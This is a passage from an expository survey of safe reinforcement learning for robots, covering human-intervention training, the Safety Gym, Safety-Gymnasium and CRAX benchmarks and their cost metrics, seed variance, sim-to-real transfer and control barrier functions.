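Human intervention has since become a practical way to train real robots, and it takes far fewer hours than the Atari estimates would suggest. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a system called HIL-SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator first demonstrates a task 20 to 30 times, then watches the robot practise and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or into trouble. The robot learns from both its own attempts and the corrections. It learned most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a computer and assembling a shelf, in 1 to 2.5 hours each, but fitting a timing belt took six. By the end of training the operator no longer had to intervene, and the final policies succeeded in every test trial.

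Much of the difference comes from better use of data. HIL-SERL starts from demonstrations and reuses old experience, and its tasks last only seconds. It also uses human corrections for a different purpose, mainly to make learning possible. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues tried training without any human help, the robot never succeeded, and with demonstrations but no corrections it averaged 49% success. They used no live corrections for one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, because they considered them impractical. They report that training did not damage the computer parts, and a low-level controller limited how the robot could press on objects. They measured success, speed and interventions, but not the number of accidents.

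The number of interventions is also a poor substitute for such a count. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, which is usually inconvenient rather than dangerous. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections.

Mobile robots, which can run into people, have also learned this way. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a delivery robot to travel down a corridor in 15 minutes, including about 7 minutes of human supervision. In 20 trials of each test, it made every emergency stop but got past fixed obstacles only 85% of the time. The failures included collisions and getting stuck.

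The newest systems automate most of the operator's work. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other carries out a programmed plan for the task. A scheduler learns when to use each helper and when to let the policy act alone. Across five tasks on a real robot arm, a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. The final policies succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL.

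That is a large saving in labour, but the policy still needed help on 56% of training steps, counting both human and automatic interventions. When the researchers removed the programmed plans, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so some of the operator's work had moved to whoever programs the plans. A person also controlled a safety override, and used it mostly early in training, when the inexperienced policy could enter unsafe states. On the task with the longest training run, the person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds in 131 minutes. To prevent an accident, though, somebody would have to watch for all 131 minutes, and the 0.77% figure doesn't include that time.

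*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) counts failures that require a person to step in, such as a robot spilling water or breaking a glass, and describes them as inevitable when a robot explores in the real world. Its method predicts such failures and switches to a recovery policy prepared in advance, which reduced them by 73% in real-world training.

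## Safety Gym and its successors: a shared measure of safety, and its price

Researchers who train robots with human help report interventions, success rates or failures that needed a person, and these numbers are hard to compare. Research in simulators had the same problem when Ray and colleagues surveyed it in 2019, because papers used different tasks and judged results in different ways. Some researchers counted every unsafe event during training. Others plotted cost against training time and preferred the method whose curve seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes. Standard reinforcement learning had used the Atari games as a common test since 2012. The nearest equivalent for safety was a set of small grid worlds from 2017, only one of which dealt with safe exploration.

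Safety Gym was OpenAI's attempt to provide a common test. It is free software that runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

Each Safety Gym environment puts a simulated robot on a flat floor among obstacles. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. Car has two driven wheels that it must coordinate. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it must first learn to walk. The robot's task is to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. It senses nearby objects through readings like those of a laser scanner.

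Safety Gym has five kinds of danger. "Hazards" are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter. Vases are small blocks that it must not touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and "gremlins" are moving objects. The fifth danger is pressing the wrong button in the button task.

Safety Gym combines three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty into 27 environments. Nine contain no dangers, so a researcher can check whether a method can do the task. The other 18 are constrained, half with some dangers and half with many. Safety Gym rearranges the objects at random before every episode, which stops an agent from memorizing a route, as the Brute did in Atari.

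The cost is 1 at any step when the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues calculate three measures from reward and cost. The return is the average total reward per episode. The episodic cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode, which they compare with the cost limit. The cost rate is the fraction of all steps in a training run that were unsafe, so it includes accidents that happened before the policy was finished. They rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it, regardless of reward.

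They set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps, and trained Point and Car for 10 million steps. A training run that kept exactly to the limit from beginning to end would therefore contain

10,000,000 × 25 / 1,000 = 250,000 unsafe steps.

Safety Gym counts an agent as safe even if about 2.5% of its steps are unsafe. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, which allows 2.5 million unsafe steps. Testing one method on all 18 environments, with three seeds each, allows 54 million, whereas Saunders and colleagues had aimed for zero. The total is less alarming than it sounds, because many of these steps consist of standing in a painted circle.

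### The first results

Ray and colleagues compared PPO with four other methods. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older relative of PPO, also limits how much the policy can change in one update and also ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are the Lagrangian versions of these two. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), introduced in 2017, is a version of TRPO that calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update to try to stay within the cost limit throughout training.

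The table gives each result as a fraction of PPO's. "Excess cost" counts only the cost above the limit. If PPO averaged 65 unsafe steps per episode, for example, its excess would be 40, and a method with a score of 0.593 would average about 49.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate | Return, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 |
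| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but lost two-thirds to three-quarters of the return. On Doggo they earned almost no return. PPO and TRPO both taught that robot to walk, so the robot itself was not the obstacle. CPO kept more than half of PPO's return on Doggo, but its excess cost there was slightly higher than PPO's.

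CPO's overall result was surprising because, in the 2017 paper that introduced it, CPO had enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Joshua Achiam, the first author of that paper, also co-wrote the benchmark that contradicted it. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a network that the 2017 version had used to predict failures, and they warn that their hand-tuning may not show any method at its best. CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, and it ranks below them only because the ranking rule puts staying within the limit ahead of reward.

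Ray and colleagues called the full set of 18 environments "computationally taxing" and recommended six of them to researchers with little computing power. Including Doggo's longer runs, this cuts the training for one method from about 2.2 billion steps to 450 million. But only one of the six has the dense obstacles of the hardest level, and the methods look better on the smaller set. TRPO-Lagrangian's return rises from 0.331 to 0.565, and CPO's from 0.784 to 1.021. A group that runs only these six would get a more optimistic picture of the field than one that runs all 18.

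### What a cost limit leaves out

The three measures are better than comparing curves by eye. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened, and anyone can check the figure by running the same code. But the cost signal treats all unsafe steps alike, so a robot that parks in a forbidden circle for 25 steps gets the same score as one that hits 25 vases. An average over episodes also doesn't show how the cost is distributed, so nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 have the same average as ten episodes with 25 each.

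Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, argue that a limit per episode suits things like energy use, where only the total matters, but doesn't suit accidents. Lowering the limit to nearly zero doesn't solve this. In an episode of thousands of steps a single mistake breaks the limit, and the total gives little indication of which action was to blame, so the agent often either stops improving or still exceeds the limit. They prefer to constrain a forecast at every step:

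c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ 0.1,

where c₀ is the cost now, c₁ the cost one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead adds 0.37 to the forecast, so the agent has to change course well before it happens.

They tested five methods that aimed for zero cost on six tasks, with five seeds each. On a running task with a speed limit, an ordinary agent broke the limit in 95% of test steps, while their new method did so in 0.6%. On a harder task from Safety Gym, a Lagrangian method that aimed for zero cost was still unsafe in 2.5% of test steps, which happens to be the rate that Ray and colleagues' limit allows.

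Ray and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of the cost rate. A training run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure of how long violations last, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). To calculate it, one divides the length of the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps in each training episode by the length of the episode, takes the largest result in each batch of episodes, and averages these maximums over all batches. For example, if two 50-step episodes each contain eight unsafe steps, but all eight are consecutive in the first and the longest sequence in the second is three, the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.06.

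The paper reports EMCC for each third of training, using only the worst 10% of batches. One of its test tasks is a simple two-dimensional world in which the agent is drawn towards the centre of a forbidden area. The comparison there was between CPO and WCSAC, a method that tries to limit the average cost of its worst episodes:

| Measure | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate over all of training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
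| EMCC, first third | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the final policy (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC are equally safe by cost rate. CPO is safer by EMCC, because WCSAC's worst episodes late in training still contained continuous violations that lasted half the episode. But WCSAC's final policy was almost perfectly safe, while CPO's exceeded the limit.

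EMCC can mislead too. In the same world, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest late scores because it had settled on driving through the forbidden area by the shortest route. Its violations were brief, but it committed one every time, and its final policy was well over the limit. Batch size also affects the score. CPO's batches held ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. This puts CPO at a disadvantage, so its lower scores are more convincing, but the difference in batch size complicates other comparisons in the paper.

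No such measure can detect harm that the cost function omits. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, a vase stands in the room, but the cost function does not count collisions with it. An agent could knock the vase over in every episode and still rank as safe.

This is an instance of the critics' objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues also argue that a system learning costs from people should need less human data, because separating "do" from "don't" narrows the search. This is plausible, but Safety Gym's results cannot support it, since people wrote all the cost functions by hand. Ray and colleagues left learned costs and the transfer of safe behaviour to new tasks for later work.

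### Safety-Gymnasium: the same methods in different code

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Safety Gym as one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. By then, the program that connected Safety Gym to MuJoCo was already obsolete. It had received no updates or support since 2021 and worked only with particular versions of other tools.

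Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark as *Safety-Gymnasium*, which runs directly on MuJoCo. They added new robots, running tasks with speed limits, more realistic camera images, and tasks in which several agents control one body. They also published a library of 16 methods and tested them on 54 environments.

To check their library, they also ran the same methods in older code. On a simulated humanoid with a speed limit, CPO earned 71% of unconstrained PPO's reward in their version, 36% in another library and 5% in OpenAI's. All three versions stayed within the cost limit. But when the Point robot had to reach goals, OpenAI's version of PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than theirs and stayed within the limit, which theirs exceeded by half. These differences are as large as many of those reported between methods, so a researcher who compares a new method with somebody else's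 old code may be measuring a difference in the code rather than in the methods.

Their results also give reason to reconsider CPO. PPO-Lagrangian's final policies stayed within the cost limit on 14 of 20 navigation tasks. CPO's did so on only eight, but so did those of TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest excess cost in 2019. CPO met the limit on all six running tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian on five. During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the limit than CPO's, because its penalty weight changes only after the cost has changed. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* also found a lower cost rate for CPO than for TRPO-Lagrangian on all three Safety-Gymnasium tasks it used. The evidence favours PPO-Lagrangian for a safe final policy in navigation and CPO for steadier training, but neither result holds across all tasks.

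The legged robot remained difficult. On the easier goal task, CPO now earned 30% of PPO's return while staying within the limit. On the harder one, PPO scored 42.04, and none of the eight constrained methods scored more than 0.28. These results came four years after Safety Gym's release and are some of the clearest evidence that safe methods can do less than standard ones, even in a simulator, where nothing can break.

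### Moving the simulator onto a graphics chip

Both benchmarks calculate the physics mainly on a computer's ordinary processor. A graphics chip has thousands of small processors that perform the same calculation on different numbers, so it is well suited to simulating thousands of copies of one robot at once. In 2021 two general simulators, Brax and Isaac Gym, moved the physics onto such chips. The simulation and the neural network can then run on the same chip, so data no longer have to move between the two processors.

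Safe reinforcement learning was slow to adopt simulation on graphics chips. Safety-Gymnasium included a few tasks built on Isaac Gym, in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball and incur a cost when a finger bends too far. Its navigation and running tasks still ran on the ordinary processor. CRAX, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, moved tasks of both kinds to the graphics chip and added new ones, such as walking under a low ceiling or with some feet off the ground.

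Tomilin and colleagues measured the speed of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on the same computer. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few copies of an environment, but it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second with a humanoid and about a million on two simpler tasks, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics chip, and they estimate that the equivalent in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. That estimate may be too low, because eight methods on eight tasks at three levels, with ten seeds each and 500 million steps per run, come to 960 billion steps, which would take about a year and a half at 20,000 steps per second.

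This is good but limited evidence that slow experiments held the field back. For about five years, most safety researchers worked with much slower tools than their colleagues used on similar simulated robots. The delay came from the need to rebuild the safety tasks for faster technology that already existed, not from danger.

Faster simulation also makes it easier to ignore failures. A CRAX run lasts 500 million steps, 50 times as long as a Point run in Safety Gym. A CRAX run that stays at a limit of 25 units of cost per 1,000 steps accumulates 12.5 million units. The benchmark's six-legged robot chooses 20 actions per second, so a physical copy would have to walk nonstop for 289 days to gather as much experience.

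The technology also suits some kinds of method better than others. Ray and colleagues had recommended work on methods that keep a memory of past experience or use a model, to reduce the number of unsafe events during training. On CRAX, one method with such a memory took 41 minutes per run, compared with 13 for PPO. Tomilin and colleagues found that memory-based methods performed about as well as the others, but they did not test any model-based methods.

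### What faster tests found

The main comparison covers eight tasks at three levels, or 24 cases. A method wins a case if it earns the most reward of the methods that stay within the cost limit.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Cases within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight while cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Solves for a small policy change within the limit, then fits the network to it | 6 | 83% |
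| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, otherwise reduces cost | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty weight gradually | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the penalty weight with a more responsive controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | Subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Shows the agent how much of its cost allowance is left | 1 | 25% |

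No method is best in every case. PPO-Lagrangian stays within the limit most reliably, but it rarely earns the most reward. P3O wins most often but exceeds the limit in more than a quarter of cases. PPO's two wins come from cases where even an agent that ignores cost stays within the limit, so those cases test ordinary performance rather than safety. The comparison did not include CPO.

P3O also looks less successful when violations during training are counted. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the methods exceeded the limit during training on the easiest level, and P3O exceeded it the most on almost every task. With the humanoid under a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. Both Lagrangian methods also broke the limit during training on this task but ended within it.

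Four methods mostly failed to learn from camera images of 64 by 64 pixels, which replaced direct sensor readings. None learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, agents earned less reward and found it harder to stay within the limit. Ordinary PPO also failed on the same five tasks, so the difficulty there is learning from images at all. Constraints add to the difficulty on the other three.

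Changing one setting, PPO's limit on policy change per update, could overturn part of the ranking. CRAX took its default of 30% from Brax, whose developers had tuned it for robots without safety limits. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it to 10% on the box-pushing task, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, with cost still close to the limit. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting and had been clearly ahead of the other three, scored about 50. Hamilton and colleagues had found that carefully tuning a new method can give it an apparent advantage. Here, FOCOPS gained one from a default that nobody had chosen to favour any method.

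### How many seeds a comparison needs

Repeated runs of the same method can end very differently. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each task at the easiest level, then calculated how precisely they could have estimated the average score with fewer runs. They express this precision as the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true average 95% of the time.

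| Seeds | Half-width, as a share of the average score |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | about 40% |
| 5 | about 22% |

Suppose one method averages 50 points over three seeds and another averages 65. With half-widths of 40%, the intervals run from 30 to 70 and from 39 to 91, so the 30% lead could easily be luck. With five seeds, the intervals would still overlap, at 39 to 61 and 51 to 79. Adding seeds narrows the intervals only slowly, and some tasks need many more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% when Point had to reach goals, but about 30% when it had to push a box.

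A narrow interval from three seeds isn't reliable either. On the box-pushing task and a robot-arm task, the first three runs happened to agree, but the next 17 varied much more. Tomilin and colleagues used three seeds in their own experiments with settings, including those on the box-pushing task, although the jump from about 30 to 81 appeared in three different methods.

These figures suggest that many older comparisons are weaker than they look, since Safety Gym's baselines used three seeds per environment, as did the experiments with EMCC. But this is an inference from one benchmark to others, and the 40% can't be transferred directly, because CRAX has deliberately harder navigation tasks, longer runs and a different selection of methods. In the one task that Tomilin and colleagues matched closely, a four-legged robot with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian reached similar reward and cost in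 both benchmarks but learned about twice as fast in CRAX.

Chance probably doesn't explain the largest differences reported in 2019, such as an excess cost of 0.593 for CPO against 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian, because each figure averages 54 runs across all 18 environments. The smaller gap in return between the two Lagrangian methods is less certain, and a ranking on any single environment is less certain still. Running more seeds would not remove the differences between versions of the code.

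Repeating the old tests properly would now take fairly little computing time. Running five seeds on all 18 Safety Gym environments, with the original training lengths, requires 3.6 billion steps per method. At the speeds that Tomilin and colleagues measured for Safety-Gymnasium, one computer would simulate those steps in two days to two weeks, even without a version of the simulator that runs on graphics chips.

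## Robots: the expense of physical trials and the limits of simulation

The robots in Safety Gym and CRAX are simulated. A physical robot wears out, cannot run faster than real time, and needs somebody to pick it up when it falls. Researchers who ignore safety face the same problems.

### Robot arms that practised for months

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google try to pick up household objects from metal bins, making more than 800,000 attempts over two months. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, they used the results to train a neural network that predicts from a camera image whether a given movement will end in a successful grasp. They regard this as a type of reinforcement learning because the network, like DQN's, estimates the future reward of an action. The finished system failed on 17.5% of its attempts to empty a bin.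 A version trained on roughly the first eighth of the data failed on 47.5%, so a laboratory with a much smaller budget would have had a much worse robot.

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) came closer to standard reinforcement learning. Its method learns Q, as DQN does, but cannot compare every action because an arm can move in infinitely many ways. It scores 64 random movements, scores 64 more that resemble the best six, and picks from those. Seven arms collected 580,000 grasps over four months, in about 800 robot hours. A policy trained only on these stored grasps succeeded in 87% of attempts with new objects. Success rose to 96% after the policy made about 28,000 more grasps while still learning. Adding less than 5% more data cut failures by more than two-thirds, which suggests that fresh practice on hardware improves a policy much more than the same amount of old data.

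The 800 robot hours come to about 114 hours per arm, or 4% of the four months. Most of the expense therefore came from owning seven arms and running a laboratory for them. The expense also limited what the team could learn. Each experiment reused data from the previous one. Kalashnikov and colleagues say this made controlled comparisons on the real robots harder, so they ran the more careful comparisons in a simulator.

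Danger mattered much less. An arm that misses leaves the object in the bin, and after a successful grasp it can drop the object back, so nobody has to reset the task. In the 2016 experiment, people only swapped the objects and switched the system on. The grippers did wear unevenly, though, and Levine and colleagues thank several people for maintaining the robots. In the 2018 experiment, staff replaced the objects every four hours during business hours and left the arms unattended at night and on weekends. Both teams chose a task in which failure does almost no harm, and both measured successful grasps rather than damage.

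### How much faster a simulator is

QT-Opt allowed up to 20 decisions per grasp, so the 580,000 grasps contain at most 11.6 million decisions, or about four per second for each arm. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which presents a robot simulator of the same name, reports over 1.6 million steps per second on eight graphics chips for a simulated arm opening a drawer, including the time spent on learning. At this rate, 11.6 million steps take about seven seconds.

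This comparison overstates the simulator's advantage. The drawer task doesn't use camera images, which would make the simulation much slower, and one simulated step may represent less time than one of QT-Opt's decisions. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, a simulation of one humanoid robot with three cameras ran at only 4 to 6 times real time on one processor core.

The difference matters most for robots that can fall. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) puts the practice needed for stable walking at tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real robot. The robot would wear out and sometimes fall badly, and somebody would have to watch it and set it upright. Training in simulation can take minutes, as in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). That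 paper also describes PPO as the de facto standard for training robots in simulators, and often the only method that widely used software supports, largely because it is easy to run on thousands of simulated robots at once. Like A3C, though, PPO discards its experience after brief use, which would make it too expensive for most laboratories to train on a physical robot.

### Randomizing the simulator

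Most researchers therefore train a policy in a simulator and then run it on the robot. The policy usually performs worse on the robot because of uncorrected differences between the simulator and reality. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. The main remedy is domain randomization, which trains the policy in so many varied versions of the simulator that reality looks like one more variation.

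OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known early example. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered hand to turn a block to a requested position. The policy earned reward for bringing the block closer to the target and 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the block.

They first measured the real hand and adjusted the simulator to match it, but they still called the result "a rough approximation". The simulated surfaces were rigid, and the simulated motors turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand's motors pull on tendons.

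At the start of every episode, the computer then drew new physical properties at random and kept them fixed until the episode ended.

| Property | Range, relative to the starting value |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95–105% |
| Mass of the object and of each part of the hand | 50–150% |
| Surface friction | 70–130% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75–150% |
| Damping in the joints | 30–300% |

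Next, they added faults that the simulator lacked, such as delayed commands, slack in the motors, tracking markers that briefly disappear, and small random pushes on the object.

They used PPO to train one policy with memory across all these versions. The properties stay fixed within an episode, so the policy can use its memory of the first few movements to adjust to the block's weight or a finger's speed. They trained a second network to locate the block in images with random lighting, textures and camera positions. They then ran the policy on the physical hand with no further training.

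A pool of 384 machines produced about two years of simulated experience per hour. *DeXtreme* (2022), a later robot-hand project, used about 42 years of simulated experience in total.

The OpenAI team also did not give the policy the readings from the hand's touch sensors, because they would have been difficult to simulate. The policy had to handle contact using only the positions of the fingertips and the block. This worked for turning a block, but a robot that has to limit how hard it presses on something would need the touch readings.

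### A humanoid that fetches bowls

*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to a harder task. A Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, has to walk up to a bowl in an unfamiliar room and pick it up, guided by cameras on its head and wrist. A scripted controller that knew every object's exact position first carried out the task in about 150,000 simulated indoor scenes. The policy learned to imitate the controller from camera images and then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

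In the second stage, the computer made eight attempts from the same starting state, which is possible only in a simulator, and made the actions in the above-average attempts more likely. The demonstrations amounted to about 650 hours of robot experience, not far below QT-Opt's 800, and took about 40 hours to generate on a single graphics chip.

| Policy | Success in simulation (100 trials) | Success on the real robot |
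|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% (22 of 30) |
| Imitation only | 67% | 56.7% (17 of 30) |
| Imitation only, with a different image network | 42% | 0 of 10 |
| Imitation only, with absolute instead of relative joint targets | 45% | 0 of 10 |

A robot trained only in simulation fetched the bowl in nearly three-quarters of the real trials, which is a strong result. But the last two rows show that the sim-to-real gap varies between policies. Both variants worked fairly often in simulation and never on the robot, and nothing in their simulated scores indicated that they would fail. The gap is also hard to measure. For the best policy, it is about ten percentage points, with a standard error of about nine. A version trained to fetch many kinds of object had a 62% success rate in simulation. Rayyan and colleagues describe it as noticeably less robust on the real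 robot, but don't give a success rate.

### Why transfer says less about safety

A success rate counts all failures equally, so a humanoid that stops short of the bowl and one that falls onto the table both score 0. A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can also succeed if the inaccuracies rarely affect the task, but its safety depends on the cases where they do, which often involve contact.

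Rayyan and colleagues explain that walking has transferred more easily than handling objects because a walking robot touches little except the floor, while contact between hands and objects is harder to model. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys tasks that need sustained, changing contact, such as grinding a surface, inserting a peg or massaging a person. Picking up a bowl does not count, because the contact stays fixed after the grasp. The survey identifies several reasons why safety is hard to establish in such tasks.

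One difficulty is that the physics changes abruptly on contact. A tool moves freely, hits a surface, sticks and then slides, and different equations apply at each stage. A safety proof that assumes smooth motion may no longer hold at the moment of contact.

A small error in position can also produce a large force. Suppose a controller pushes towards its target with 10 newtons for every millimetre it is away. In free air, a 5 mm error is harmless. But if the simulated table was slightly too low and the target lies 5 mm inside the real one, the robot presses on the table with 50 newtons. One of the survey's example safety rules limits the force on a cable to 5 newtons, which this controller would exceed with an error of more than half a millimetre.

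Data on failures and near misses during contact are also scarce, which makes it hard to correct the simulator where accuracy matters most. People are even harder to simulate, as Saunders and colleagues pointed out when they tried human supervision on Atari games.

The newest general-purpose robots add to the problem. Vision-language-action models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, observe that these models' mistakes can do irreversible physical harm, that one error can lead to others over a long task, and that a safety check may come too late if it takes too long to compute. They also find that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what the models can do. This directly supports the claim of a lag, although most of these models learn by imitating demonstrations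 rather than by reinforcement learning.

### Control barrier functions

Some researchers build safety into the simulated training itself. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, do this with a control barrier function, a formula that gives the robot's current safety margin. The margin, h, is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot near a pillar, h can be the distance between their surfaces. The rule is that h may never shrink faster than a fixed multiple of itself:

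rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the pillar may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre the limit is half a metre per second, and at the surface it is zero. A robot that always obeys the rule slows down as it gets closer and never hits the pillar.

A safety filter enforces the rule by replacing a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. In the pillar example, it reduces movement towards the pillar just enough to satisfy the rule and leaves sideways movement unchanged. The rule assumes continuous time, but a simulator advances in small steps, so Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error becomes negligible as the steps get shorter.

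During training, they filter every action and subtract reward whenever the filter intervenes. The finished policy runs without the filter because a real humanoid has limited computing power and only a noisy estimate of its position. To separate the effects of filtering and the penalty, they tested several versions on a simple simulated task, moving a point to a goal past obstacles, in more than 1,000 random layouts.

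| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained with no protection. Hamilton and colleagues had found the same dependence in their spacecraft docking agents. The penalty prevented this dependence, and training with the penalty alone worked almost as well as training with both when there was no filter at test time. Training with both had a clearer advantage when the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, at 91.7% against 87.6%. Removing the filter still raises the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

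Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for a Unitree G1 in 4,096 parallel simulations and ran them on the real robot. The robot steered around obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on the stairs and stumbled. These hardware tests are demonstrations, with no reported failure rate. A person has to write a barrier function for each danger. The one for stairs measures the distance between the swinging foot and the next step, so it covers tripping but not, for example, walking into somebody on the stairs.

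### Safe exploration on a real car

CBF-RL keeps all its exploration in the simulator, whereas *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lets a physical machine explore. Its model-based method learns several models of how the machine moves, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts a policy only if the predicted cost stays within the limit in every model. Suppose the limit is 5 and five models predict costs of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The average is 3, so a method that checked only the average would accept the policy, but this one rejects it. As data accumulate, the models' predictions move closer together and more policies become acceptable. The method also requires each episode to provide enough new information, which prevents the machine from only repeating behavior the data already cover.

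The test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind a tyre obstacle. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy the car lost in hitting the tyres. In three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and kept this loss within the set limit throughout. A version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training.

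This is real safe exploration on hardware, but under favourable conditions. The car started with a policy and models prepared from recorded drives, and somebody had to return it to the start after each episode. The researchers prove that their method is safe with high probability, but for a different kind of model from the neural networks that controlled the car. The safety limit also applies to the expected cost of an episode, so it doesn't rule out a single hard crash. The obstacle was a stack of tyres, so even hitting it would have done little harm.

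### Who can afford physical experiments

Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, argue that only groups that can afford the equipment can do this research. OpenAI's robot hand sat in a cage with 16 tracking cameras and three ordinary ones, and the project had a team of 16. Google's grasping experiments needed a laboratory with seven robot arms. To check or extend such results, another group has to build an equivalent system or get access to the original. Each system also comes with its own tests, so results from different laboratories are hard to compare.

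One alternative to a physical robot costs less than 400 dollars, plus two computers. One computer runs an Atari game, and the other plays it using a camera pointed at the screen and a device that imitates a keyboard. The agent therefore faces delays, blurred images and imperfect controls, as a robot does, but a bad move only loses points.

An agent trained in the usual Atari simulator did very badly on this system. Zhou and colleagues put the loss at 1,160% of human-level performance. A loss above 100% is possible because trained agents can score many times as much as a person. When they trained DQN directly on the physical system, it reached about 49% of human level after 10 million steps.

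The platform makes it cheap to study the sim-to-real gap, and many more groups could use it to repeat each other's experiments. It is much less useful for safety research, because part of what makes it affordable also makes it harmless. A researcher could define some moves as unsafe, as Saunders and colleagues did, and count them under realistic delays, but the experiment would still lack contact forces, falls and bystanders.

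### Whether better simulators would be enough

If simulators keep improving, safe exploration may seem unnecessary, because a policy trained in simulation only has to be safe once it is finished. Researchers can also simulate dangerous situations, such as a hard push on a staircase, that a real robot would meet too rarely to learn from. Nearly all modern research on walking robots already relies on training in simulation. On this view, researchers would do better to improve simulators than to work on keeping training safe.

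In *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on simulation and control, Recht (2026) writes that nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be. More detail does not always help. In one self-driving experiment he mentions, a crude model did as well as a more accurate one. But he argues that safety requires a model to be exactly right in certain places, and that engineers usually can't tell in advance which ones.

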